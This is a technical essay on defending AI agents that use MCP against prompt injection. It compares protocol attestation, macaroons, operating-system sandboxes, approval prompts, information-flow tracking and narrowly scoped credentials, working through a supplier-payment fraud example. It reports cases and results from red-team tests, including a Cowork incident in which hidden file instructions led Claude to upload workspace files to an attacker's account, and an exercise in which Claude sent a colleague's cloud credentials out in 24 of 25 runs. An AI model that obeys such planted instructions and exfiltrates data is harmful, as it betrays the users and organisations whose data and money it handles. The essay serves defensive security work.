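The main results give AttestMCP a rate of 8.7% against attacks that spread between servers, the same as the rate for strict isolation. But AttestMCP asks the user by default, and the rate for that setting is 31.7%. Either the researchers ran the evaluation in a stricter mode than the default, or the main results contain the wrong number.

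If the AttestMCP tests used strict isolation, the improvement also stopped agents from completing about a third of the tasks they could otherwise do, including ordinary work such as reading a configuration file through one server and then querying a database through another. If the tests used the default setting, attacks between servers fell by about half, not by the reported 86%. Using the default's 31.7% success rate for those attacks raises the simple average of AttestMCP's four rates from about 13% to about 19%.

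The overall figures are also inconsistent with each other. If both are averages over the four attack types with the same weights, any weights that give 52.8% for plain MCP give at least 13.8% with AttestMCP, not the reported 12.4%. The discrepancy is small, and AttestMCP would still look effective if it were corrected, but 12.4% shouldn't be treated as a precise measurement.

The isolation figures suggest that much of the benefit came from the host blocking transfers of information between servers or asking the user first. Maloyan and Namiot implemented AttestMCP as a client-side layer, and a host could enforce the same isolation without any change to MCP. Instructing the model never to move data between servers without confirmation did much less, lowering attack success from 61.3% to 47.2%. They acknowledge that the 31.7% figure for user approval depends on users not developing consent fatigue.

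Proponents answer the objection that these protections are the host's job by arguing that hosts can skip them because the specification doesn't require them. If MCP required hosts to label where text came from and to isolate servers, a tester could show that a host that did neither was violating the specification. This is a reasonable case for a stronger rule, but the protocol would supply only the rule, and the host would still have to enforce it.

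The signatures could have done little against instructions hidden in retrieved data. If an honest mail server delivers a fraudster's email, the certificate and HMAC are both valid. The fall from 47.8% to 18.4% in that row may have come from isolation, which would have blocked a follow-up call to another server, but the paper doesn't separate the causes. It says most of the attacks that still succeeded were of this kind, which it concedes "cannot be solved at the protocol layer".

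### What a signed server has proved

Certificates address a real problem even if they don't stop injection. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers, and 73% had users run code directly from GitHub without verifying its integrity. Attestation, which is signed evidence of a server's identity or of what someone has approved it to do, would let hosts refuse unknown software.

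Metere's proposal, Attested Tool-Server Admission (ATSA), is a worked-out version of this idea. A server publishes a short document at a fixed web address. For the payment server it might look like this:

```
{"v": 1, "id": "com.example.pay", "publisher": "Example Payments",
 "version": "2.3", "clearance": "confidential",
 "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
 "netAllowedHosts": ["pay.example.com"],
 "signerKeyId": "example-2026", "signature": "..."}
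```

The signature covers every other field. The clearance is the most sensitive level of data that the server may handle, on a ranked scale. Before using any tool, the host looks up the signer's key in its own list of trusted keys, which it locks at startup. It confirms that the key hasn't expired and that its owner is allowed to vouch for this level of clearance, and then verifies the signature. Last, it checks that the clearance is high enough for the work and that the server's address is on the document's list. In strict mode, the host refuses to connect if any check fails. The server can't raise its own clearance, because changing that field invalidates the signature.

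The host keeps a separate list of permitted tools for each server it admits, and refuses calls to any other tool before a message reaches the network. If the mail server's list contains only `mail.read`, an injected request to delete the mailbox fails even if the server offers a tool that does it.

To test this, Metere had a language model generate 27,025 different disguised or misspelled tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the host refused them all. This is useful evidence that the code works, but the host was almost certain to pass, since the tool check accepts only exact matches and the model had no signing key. Metere leaves the harder case, an agent that misuses a permitted tool, to other controls.

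A properly signed server can still do a lot of damage by returning false results or hiding instructions in them. It can also rewrite its tool descriptions after admission, because ATSA's signature doesn't cover them. Metere proposes a separate monitor that records each tool's definition at first use and compares later versions with it. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), an individual proposal to the internet's main standards body, would have servers sign their tool definitions and every message. A host could then detect a description that someone had altered in transit, but a harmful description written by the publisher would still have a valid signature.

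A certificate also shows only that someone passed the issuer's checks. In the survey of installation guides, malicious servers most often reached users through package names that closely resembled real ones. Under AttestMCP, the owner of such a package could presumably get a valid certificate in that name. A user who missed the misspelling in the package name might also miss it in the certificate.

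Much of ATSA works without the protocol, as its first use shows. Enclawed built the mechanism so that its agent could use Google's Gmail server, which publishes no attestation document. The host relies instead on a configuration that Enclawed signed and on its own list of permitted tools. The standard would matter more for a company that uses dozens of servers and can't prepare a configuration for each.

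*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much larger change. Under its design, every user, agent, server and outside resource registers and receives a digital credential, and the two ends of a connection authenticate each other. Each tool call carries a "security context" that includes the chain of people and agents who delegated the task, the sensitivity of the data and a risk level. The server sends this context to a policy engine, which can permit the call, deny it or permit it with conditions such as masking part of the result. The server enforces the decision and signs its response.

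This gives a policy engine far more information than a tool name and a token. One example policy from Hou and colleagues allows a sensitive function only if the risk level is below medium and a verified human appears in the delegation chain. The supplier fraud could well pass that policy, because the clerk is a verified human who delegated the task, and someone may have classed supplier mail as low risk. A policy that compared the account number with the supplier record would catch the fraud, but SMCP doesn't supply one. Hou and colleagues list prompt injection among the risks that SMCP reduces, but they offer only a design and a table of countermeasures, with no experiment.

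Attestation can also cover the policy instead of the server. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a system in which the hardware attests to a fingerprint of the policy before any tool runs. Each call produces a signed record of which tools ran and the policy decision. If the accounts department had a rule about new bank details, an auditor could confirm that the approved version of the rule had been in force, but not whether the rule was a good one.

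MCP's maintainers list signed assertions and trust roots among the subjects for the protocol's Security Interest Group, which still has to work out how much verification belongs in the protocol and how much in a registry of servers.

### Messages that carry limited authority

Even with perfect identification, the agent still has all the authority in its token. The scope `payments:create`, for example, permits a payment to a fraudster as well as one to Harlow Paper. A more ambitious protocol would have each message carry authority for only a narrow purpose, so that the resource could refuse any request outside that purpose.

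Macaroons are a well-known way to do this. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed them in *Macaroons* (2014) to replace web cookies, which are easy to steal and carry broad authority. A macaroon is a bearer token that its holder can restrict before passing it on (Hacking Distributed, 2014). The restrictions are called caveats, and a chain of HMACs prevents later holders from removing them.

Suppose the payment server issues a macaroon that allows payments on the clerk's behalf. It chooses an identifier, `m-381`, and a secret key K that never leaves the server. It calculates the first code and gives the host the identifier and that code:

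```
s0 = HMAC(K, "m-381")
```

The clerk asks the assistant to pay Harlow Paper. The host looks up the supplier's account in the company's records and adds a caveat. To do so, it uses the previous code as the key for the next one:

```
s1 = HMAC(s0, "payee_account = 5510-2877")
```

The host gives the agent the identifier, the caveat and s1, but withholds s0. The agent reads the fraudulent email, treats it as genuine and sends the payment server a request to pay the fraudster's account, with the macaroon attached.

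The payment server finds K from the identifier and calculates s0. It then calculates s1 from s0 and the text of the caveat, and compares s1 with the code in the macaroon. The two match, so the caveat is intact. The server then checks the request against the caveat and refuses the payment because the account numbers differ.

The agent can't get around this by editing the macaroon. It would need s0 to go with the bare identifier if it deleted the caveat, or to calculate a matching code if it changed the account number, and nobody can feasibly recover s0 from s1. It can add a restriction, such as a maximum amount, because it needs only s1 to calculate the next code. A subagent that receives the restricted macaroon has even less authority, and nobody has to contact the payment server to add the restriction.

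This comes close to a key that works only for payments to one supplier. The refusal doesn't depend on the model noticing the fraud, but the host has to add the caveat, take the account number from a trustworthy record and keep s0 where the agent can't read it. The payment server also has to understand the caveat and refuse any request that doesn't satisfy it.

Kerberos, a network login system that MIT developed in the 1980s, shows that a protocol can have strong cryptography and still not limit an agent in this way. When the clerk wants to use the payment service, a central server issues a ticket containing the clerk's name, an expiry time and a new session key, and encrypts it with a secret key that only the server and the payment service have. The clerk's computer also receives the session key and must use it to prove that the ticket is its own. Unlike a bearer token, the ticket is useless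 to a thief who doesn't also have the session key. But the ticket mainly establishes who is calling, and the service decides what that person may do. An assistant running as the clerk has both the ticket and the session key, so it can request any payment that the clerk could.

Object-capability protocols, such as Cap'n Proto's remote-call system, go further than macaroons. They apply Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy across a network, by making the reference to an object the permission to use it. A program can send messages only to objects it holds references to, and it can't make up a reference to someone else's object. The host could give the agent a reference to an object that pays Harlow Paper and accepts only an amount. The fraudster's email can contain an account number, but the object doesn't accept one, so the agent can't express the fraudulent request. The software at the other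 end still has to keep track of who holds which references. MCP deliberately doesn't treat possession of its own identifiers as permission.

Choosing the limits is difficult for all these designs. "Pay Harlow Paper" translates easily into a caveat, but "Deal with anything routine" doesn't, because nobody knows in advance which suppliers have written. *CAPMAS* (2026), a system that uses macaroons when one agent delegates to another, treats this as its central problem and argues that no method can derive exactly the minimum privileges from every request in ordinary language. Instead, it trains models to place requests and privileges with related meanings close together, and selects the privileges nearest to the request. A bad match would block the task or grant too much. Still, the system selects the privileges before delegation, so hostile text that the agent reads afterwards can't add to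 them.

For the clerk's vague request, the best caveat is probably that the payee's account must match the approved supplier record. The payment server would have to make that comparison itself, and it could do so without macaroons. A macaroon would let the host require the comparison for this particular task and add limits that the payment server's owner hadn't thought of.

### When an authorized agent has been misled

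The main objection to enforcement in the protocol is that an authentic message from an authorized agent passes every authenticity check, however badly someone has misled the agent. In the supplier fraud, AttestMCP would find valid certificates and correct codes. ATSA would find an approved server and an approved tool, because the clerk's work requires `payment.create`. Cryptography can show that the message came from the assistant and that nobody changed it, but the fraudster only needed to influence the decision to send it.

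This objection seems to show that signatures can't stop prompt injection, and the designers largely accept it. Metere explicitly excludes a server that misbehaves within its permitted tools, as well as the content that crosses an approved connection. Signatures still help against impersonation, tampering and forged approvals.

The objection assumes that the agent has broad authority. It is much weaker when a protocol limits that authority before anyone has a chance to mislead the agent. The macaroon above, for example, restricts payment to an account that the host fixed before the agent opened the email, so the agent's reasons, good or bad, don't affect who gets paid.

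Enforcement in the protocol would still leave some risk, because an agent can do harm within narrow limits. A dishonest supplier with a genuine account can send an inflated invoice, and a caveat restricting the account number won't block the payment. Permitted calls can also cause harm in combination. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential file with one tool and emails it out with another. A macaroon for the email tool can restrict the recipients, but it can't determine whether the text of a message came from that file. That requires a component that tracks data from one call to the next. Acharya and Gupta compared 12 existing defences with a list of 23 kinds of attack and found that none covered more than 34% of the list. This figure doesn't account for how often each kind of attack occurs, so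 it is a rough guide at best, but it is consistent with the view that no single check will be enough.

Adoption is another problem for the reply. A compulsory check protects everyone only once everyone has adopted it. During the changeover, AttestMCP accepts unsigned servers with a warning by default, and Maloyan and Namiot expect users to stay in that mode if most servers remain unsigned. A host that refused all unsigned servers would be safer but would lose access to most of the tools that make MCP attractive. Macaroons need even more cooperation, because each server has to be able to interpret the caveats it receives.

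Even with universal adoption, a misled agent with shell access could use the bank key on the clerk's machine without presenting a macaroon.

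## The case for restricting the agent's runtime

MCP can't prevent that use of the bank key, because a program can read a file or open a network connection without sending an MCP message. But the program has no direct access to the disk or the network, so it has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can refuse. The kernel receives the request whether it comes from an MCP server, a shell command or a program the model just wrote, and its decision doesn't depend on whether the model has been deceived. The kernel's check comes much closer than a message format can to meeting Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the check.

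The companies that build coding agents have put much of their security work into the runtime, and MCP's own maintainers make the runtime responsible for some of the guarantees users want.

### Hints and contracts

The Model Context Protocol project explained its position in its March 2026 post on tool annotations. Apart from a display title, there are four of these hints:

| Annotation | What it says if true | Default |
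|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside entities, so its output may contain untrusted text | True |

The defaults assign the highest-risk values to a tool with no annotations. Many servers omit annotations, though, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

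The server writes its own annotations, so a malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files when the agent calls it. MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers raised this problem during the original review and wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. As a compromise, the project called every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. Even a hint from an unknown server has some use if it calls for more caution. If the server wrongly marks a tool as destructive, the host shows an unnecessary prompt, but a false claim that the tool is harmless may lead the host to skip a prompt it needed.

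The project suggests asking whether each proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. Hints inform decisions and should still be useful if some servers get them wrong. A proposal whose value depends on the annotation being true needs a contract, which the post says belongs in "the authorization layer, the transport, or the runtime". It says network controls or sandboxing should provide the guarantee that a tool can't leak data.

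The post denies only that a server's description of itself can be a contract. MCP also has rules for authorization and transport, and its audience check on tokens is a contract in this sense.

### What the operating system can refuse

Coding agents need a shell to be useful, so their developers had to confront this problem early. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the sandbox for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, shell commands in the sandbox can write only to the current working directory and its subdirectories. They can read most of the computer but can contact only approved internet domains. The operating system applies these limits to every program a command starts. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts with network access turned off, and its sandbox typically limits it to the current workspace (OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*).

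Suppose the clerk's assistant ran shell commands under Claude Code's defaults. A misled assistant could read the bank key, because the default read permission is broad, but it couldn't send an order to the bank unless someone had approved the bank's domain. Adding the key's folder to the forbidden paths would block the read as well. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out any key it can read, and one with unrestricted file access can escape the sandbox and gain network access.

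The agent must also be unable to change its own limits. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) describes how Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, blocks writes to many of its configuration files and to Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. Otherwise, an agent could write a script inside the sandbox that later runs outside it.

Limits on file access give no protection within the permitted area. The agent can still ruin everything in its workspace, and a hostile document there can still reach the model.

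An MCP server on the stdio transport is already a separate process, so the operating system can confine it individually. The NSA recommends isolating each tool this way and denying it access to files and networks it doesn't need. The ledger server would then have access to its database and little else, so it couldn't read the bank key even if an attacker had altered its code.

Products don't necessarily restrict the whole runtime. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, while MCP servers "run unconstrained on the host" (Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*). To confine the servers too, a user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program, or wrap each server individually.

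Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Its local MCP servers originally ran there too, but Anthropic moved them out. According to the company's *How we contain Claude across products*, servers inside the virtual machine were harder to audit, had problems when it was updated, and couldn't work with local programs such as databases. Cowork now treats them like any other software a user might install. An agent described as sandboxed may therefore have MCP servers that run outside the sandbox.

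Local limits don't confine remote servers either. The mail and payment servers in the example run on other organizations' machines, under whatever restrictions their owners chose. The connection may not even start on the customer's network. OpenAI's developer documentation says that some MCP connections are made from the customer's environment and others by OpenAI's own service. The customer's firewall can't block the second kind. Running servers in separate processes also doesn't keep their information separate, since every server's output goes to the same model.

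### Permitted calls to permitted services

An outbound allowlist is a list of destinations that programs may contact. When OpenAI's own staff use Codex, the company allows expected destinations, blocks some unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains (OpenAI, 2026). This stops an agent from sending data directly to a server that an attacker has just set up.

An allowlist doesn't stop an agent from misusing a service on the list. Claude Code's built-in proxy, which applies the allowlist, filters traffic by hostname and doesn't decrypt it, so it can't distinguish between a download from a code-hosting site and an upload of company secrets to a stranger's account there. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as `github.com` can make data theft possible.

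Cowork had a case like this. It needs Anthropic's API to work, so that address was on the allowlist. An outside report showed that a malicious file in the user's workspace could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to that account. The proxy, working as designed, checked the destination and let the files through.

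Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant", because it permits every function available at that address. The company fixed the problem by adding a proxy that accepts only requests with the session's own token.

The supplier fraud is similar. The assistant has to reach the payment server to do its job, and `payment.create` is a permitted call. The operating system can block all access to the payment server, but it has no basis for allowing a payment to Harlow Paper's real account and refusing one to the fraudster's.

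### Approval prompts

Hosts often ask the user before taking a risky action, because a person can judge the purpose of a call. The evidence suggests that this does not work well.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A controlled study provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People may be more careful with their own files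 than the testers were with projects that weren't theirs. Even so, permission prompts are too unreliable to be a security boundary.

Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may well pay more attention when they are asked less often and about something more substantial, though plans also give them more to disagree with for reasons unrelated to security.

Sandboxes make many permission prompts unnecessary. Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced these prompts by 84% in its internal use. Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than its unsandboxed ones, but Haugland reported in February 2026 that only a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox.

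Some products now have a model review the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It let through 11% of the commands in the study, far fewer than the testers did. Anthropic describes the classifier as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary" and says that a sandbox still adds protection for unattended work.

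### Tracking where data came from

The host has much more information about a tool call than the operating system does. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) describes the host as the last programmable control point before a tool call, and finds that existing MCP defences concentrate on the tools and leave persistent gaps at the host.

Information-flow control is a systematic way for a host to restrict actions based on where data came from. The host labels data by source, keeps the labels attached as the data moves, and refuses an action if the labels break a rule. It can restrict any email from outside, so it doesn't have to decide whether the email looks malicious.

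*MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) discusses a very simple version by Tim Kellogg. Tools that expose the agent to untrusted text are red, tools that perform critical actions are blue, and the agent avoids mixing the two. This would stop the supplier fraud, but also stop the assistant from paying any genuine invoice that arrived by email.

CaMeL and Fides are finer-grained designs that build on the dual-LLM pattern. In this pattern, a privileged model plans the work and calls tools without reading untrusted text directly, while a quarantined model reads that text but can't call tools. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains that in CaMeL, the privileged model writes a program, and an interpreter runs it, using labels to track which sources each value depends on. A policy can then block a sensitive call if its inputs have the wrong labels.

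*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, which lets the model choose one step at a time. Fides labels each piece of data for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (who may read it). Anything derived from two pieces of data is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both may read the result. The two basic policies are that a consequential action must depend only on trusted data, and that information may go only to people allowed to read it.

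Fides could handle the clerk's request like this:

1. `mail.read` returns the supplier's message. Fides stores the untrusted body in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model which approved supplier, if any, is requesting payment. The answer has to be a name from the company's list or "none".
3. The planning model sees the answer, "Harlow Paper", and gets the invoice and the account number from the ledger.
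4. It calls `payment.create` with the account number from the ledger, which has a trusted label.

If the planning model tried to use the account number from the email, the policy engine would refuse the call. The fraudster can influence which supplier gets paid, but not which account receives the money. This requires relaxing the rules slightly, because the choice of supplier came from an untrusted email. Costa and colleagues allow this when the answer can carry very little information, though they didn't use constrained answers in their tests.

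They tested Fides with GPT-4o on 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Maloyan and Namiot also used, and paired the tasks with injection attacks. With no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against Fides. With checks, none succeeded against either. The checks made both agents less useful, as the share of tasks completed without an attack shows:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
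|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasize that Fides did 8 percentage points better on average than the basic agent with checks. For a company deciding whether to adopt Fides, the more relevant comparison is with the unprotected agent, and the simple average falls from 84% without protection to 50% with Fides. Some of this loss is deliberate, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy is meant to prevent. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, Fides's lead over the basic agent with checks doubled to 16 points, so the loss is probably smaller with current models.

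The perfect security result also needs qualification. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has no list of the fields attackers will use and could easily label a dangerous source as trusted. The researchers also didn't count attacks that changed a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything, although a manipulated summary could still mislead its reader.

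The tracking itself can have gaps. Garby and colleagues give an example in which a CaMeL program changes a flag only if an account balance is low. An unchanged flag reveals that the balance is high, but CaMeL doesn't mark the flag as secret because the line that would have changed it never ran. Fides is designed not to track such indirect flows. Costa and colleagues argue that a strict rule would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

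Later designs seem to lose less usefulness. Turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completes. Garby and colleagues built an agent that always enforces its rules, and it completed about as many of these tasks as CaMeL does with the checks off. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, and its underlying guarantees have machine-checked proofs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that another design completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL does with the checks on.

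These systems still need a sandbox. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, notes that information-flow guarantees rely on suitable confinement. If an agent can pass data through a shell command that the tracker doesn't cover, the labels are no longer reliable.

### Whether models resist injection well enough

Restricting the runtime might be unnecessary if models stopped obeying injected instructions, and they have become much better at resisting them. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against models available in July 2026. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer and 19.03% with full access (Anthropic).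 About half of the attacks succeeded in Maloyan and Namiot's experiment, which used different attacks and 2024 models.

For low-stakes work, this is a good reason not to accept the losses in the Fides table. An agent that summarizes public news doesn't need formal guarantees.

The argument is much weaker for payments. Trajectory Labs' attackers had optimized their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and real attackers can adapt to the model they face. Anthropic reports that on another benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.7 itself succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt but 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Even attackers who never adapt would have a 63% chance of at least one success from 1,000 hostile emails, assuming each email independently has a 0.1% chance of working.

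A measured rate also applies only to the models and attacks tested. By contrast, a network rule that blocks an unapproved address works the same way on every attempt, however persuasive the email was. Sandboxes can fail because of bugs or careless settings, but engineers can usually find and fix the specific flaw.

Training a model to resist injected text also doesn't help much when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like ordinary setup instructions. One step told Claude to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic observes that a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same. A limit on outbound traffic would have blocked the transfer regardless of who asked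 for it, and Claude couldn't have sent the credentials without access to the file.

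## The case for limiting and separating credentials

Anyone who received those cloud credentials could have used them from another computer, where a sandbox on the colleague's machine could not have stopped them. The service receives only the request and the attached credential. On this view, an agent can do exactly what some service will accept from it, so the boundary lies where issuers grant credentials and where services accept them.

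A credential check at the resource covers every route to it. A payment order may start as a `tools/call` message, a shell command or a program that the model wrote, but it has no effect until it reaches the bank. An assistant with no payment credential can't pay anyone by any of these routes.

### Whose credential the agent uses

The easiest way to connect an agent is to give it the user's own credential. But if a company's assistant makes payments with a clerk's bank credential, the bank can't distinguish the assistant from the clerk. It logs the assistant's payments under the clerk's name and can't set a lower limit for the assistant, and the company can't cut off the assistant without cutting off the clerk too.

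*RFC 8693*, an internet standard for exchanging one token for another, calls this kind of arrangement impersonation. The alternative is delegation, in which the assistant keeps its own identity and the token names both parties. The token's `sub` field still identifies the clerk, whose authority is being used, and its `act` field identifies the assistant as the party using it.

An agent's identity is harder to establish than a person's. *AI Identity* (2026) describes agents as cloneable because anyone with access to an agent's container image or API key can copy it, and nothing cryptographic distinguishes the copies. Proof-of-possession tokens are less useful to a thief because the caller must sign each request with a private key. Like Kerberos tickets, though, they don't restrain a misled agent that has the key.

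Standards for recording delegation are also incomplete. McGuinness (2026) argues in the draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to use `act` across different kinds of token, so two companies may record the same delegation differently.

### Exchanging a token for a narrower one

Suppose the clerk's token names the assistant as the actor, and the payment server has to look up a supplier in the company's records. MCP forbids the server to forward the clerk's token, and the records service should reject it anyway because it has the wrong audience. Under RFC 8693, the payment server can send the token to the company's authorization server and request a different one. Without the web encoding, the request looks like this:

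```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.com
Authorization: Basic (the payment server's own credentials)

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&resource=https://records.example.com
&scope=suppliers:read
&subject_token=(the clerk's token)
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
```

The authorization server checks the token and the payment server's credentials, applies the company's policy, and may issue a token with these contents:

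```
{"iss": "https://login.example.com",
 "aud": "https://records.example.com",
 "sub": "clerk-14",
 "scope": "suppliers:read",
 "exp": 1796461260,
 "act": {"sub": "https://pay.example.com/mcp",
         "act": {"sub": "accounts-assistant"}}}
```

The new token works at one service and permits only reading. It can also be short-lived, like a sample token in the standard that lasts one minute. The outer `act` identifies the payment server as the current actor, and the inner one identifies the assistant as an earlier actor, so an investigator can reconstruct the whole chain.

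Jones and colleagues specify, however, that earlier actors are for information only, so the records service must ignore the inner entry when it decides whether to allow the request. A company that wanted stricter rules for requests that began with an AI agent would have to apply them when it issued the token.

Another weakness is that revoking the clerk's token doesn't necessarily cancel a token that the payment server has already obtained with it, because the exchange creates no lasting link between the two. A one-minute lifetime limits how long that token stays usable. The authorization server also needs to authenticate whoever requests the exchange. Otherwise, a thief with one stolen token can exchange it for others.

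### What a credential should permit

Knowing which agent is calling doesn't settle what it should be able to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to base permissions on the current task rather than on a lasting agent identity.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, show how far common practice can be from this. Their example is a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, where developers keep code in projects called repositories. The user gives it a classic personal access token, a credential that stands in for the user's password. The token has the broad `repo` scope, so the assistant can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, on every repository the user can access. It needs two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository.

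Separate credentials for reading and writing would let the assistant do much of its work without the power to change anything. It could diagnose a failing build with a read token and obtain a write token only once it had a fix. MCP's step-up flow also delays the permission to write, but it then puts both permissions in one token.

A limit is most reliable when the resource itself enforces it. The ledger server's developer might intend it to run only harmless queries, but a bug or a malicious update could change that. The company can instead give the server a database account with these permissions:

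```
CREATE ROLE assistant_ledger LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON invoices, suppliers TO assistant_ledger;
```

A database account with only `SELECT` permission can read data but not change it. If the server tries to change a supplier's bank details through this account, the database rejects the change, even if the server's code allows it.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured the effect of such refusals. Five small open models worked on 128 tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and read malicious instructions as they worked. Hagverdiyev recorded each model's next request and submitted it unchanged several times, first with a broad token and then with tokens that covered only the actions and resources the task needed. With the broad token, the service carried out a harmful request after 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions, depending on the model. With the narrow tokens,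 it carried out no harmful requests, even though the models had made 2,054 requests outside their tasks.

The design nearly guarantees the zero, because Hagverdiyev wrote each task's list of permitted actions by hand and the service rejected everything else. The models' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. Given one more turn, they continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases, and none did any harm. The experiment didn't measure whether they completed the task correctly. Adding proof-of-possession or an outside policy engine did not measurably improve on narrow scopes alone.

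### How much a smaller grant exposes

A rough measure of a credential's exposure is the number of resources it opens multiplied by the time it remains valid. Compare a token for 200 repositories that lasts 90 days with a token for one repository that lasts 15 minutes:

```
200 repositories × 90 days         = 18,000 repository-days
1 repository × (15 / 1,440) days   ≈ 0.01 repository-days
```

The second figure is about 1.7 million times smaller. A thief who found the first token in an old log file might have weeks to search 200 repositories, but the second token would almost certainly have expired.

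The possible harm doesn't shrink in the same proportion. In 15 minutes, a misled agent can copy an entire private repository and, if the token permits writing, add a hidden flaw to the code. The measure also counts a repository containing the company's payment software the same as an abandoned experiment. A short token lifetime does little against prompt injection, which happens while the agent is working and its token is valid, so most of the protection then comes from the agent being unable to access the other 199 repositories.

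The calculation also assumes that the agent can't easily get more tokens. If an issuer gives it a new 15-minute token for any of the 200 repositories on request, the real exposure is close to that of the broad token.

### Keeping the secret from the agent

An agent can still leak a token with a narrow scope. Anthropic considered narrow scopes for Managed Agents, its hosted service for long-running agents, and decided they weren't enough. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, narrow scoping relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. In the original design, code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic moved the credentials for MCP tools into a vault outside the sandbox. When Claude calls one of these tools,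 a proxy fetches the right credential from the vault and makes the call.

A component that holds secrets and uses them on an agent's behalf is called a credential broker. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe one in detail. Suppose the accounts department moves its bank key from the clerk's disk into CapSeal. A payment would then take six steps:

1. The agent opens a session. The operating system identifies the calling process to the broker, so the agent can't pose as another program.
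2. The agent names the operation it wants. It refers to the secret only by a label:

```
{"intent": "pay_supplier",
 "cap_type": "HTTP_PROXY",
 "resource": {"secret_id": "BANK_KEY"},
 "scope": {"method": ["POST"],
           "host": "bank.example.com",
           "path_template": "/v1/payments",
           "body_schema_ref": "SupplierPayment.v1"}}
```

3. The broker checks this request against the company's policy. It can refuse, require further approval or return a handle that works only in this session.
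4. The agent sends the handle and the payment details, along with a sequence number, a single-use number and a timestamp, which let the broker reject a repeated request.
5. The broker checks that the handle is still valid and that the request has the permitted method, address, size and structure. It then adds the key, sends the request to the bank, removes any credentials from the response and returns the result.
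6. The broker records the event in a log designed to reveal tampering.

With CapSeal, the agent never has the key, so an injected instruction can't make the agent disclose it. In tests by Jin and colleagues, scripted attempts to extract an API key succeeded every time against two systems that gave the agent direct access, and never against CapSeal. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request. The tests don't show that CapSeal prevents misuse of a key, because attempts to use credentials for forbidden operations failed against all three systems, including the two without CapSeal.

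A broker can keep a key secret and still use it to make a fraudulent payment. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a similar proxy for AI agents in healthcare, notes that an attacker who takes over the agent gains access to the proxy, though not to the credentials. The attacker can then request anything the policy permits. If `SupplierPayment.v1` requires only an amount and a valid account number, the broker will use the company's key to pay the fraudster.

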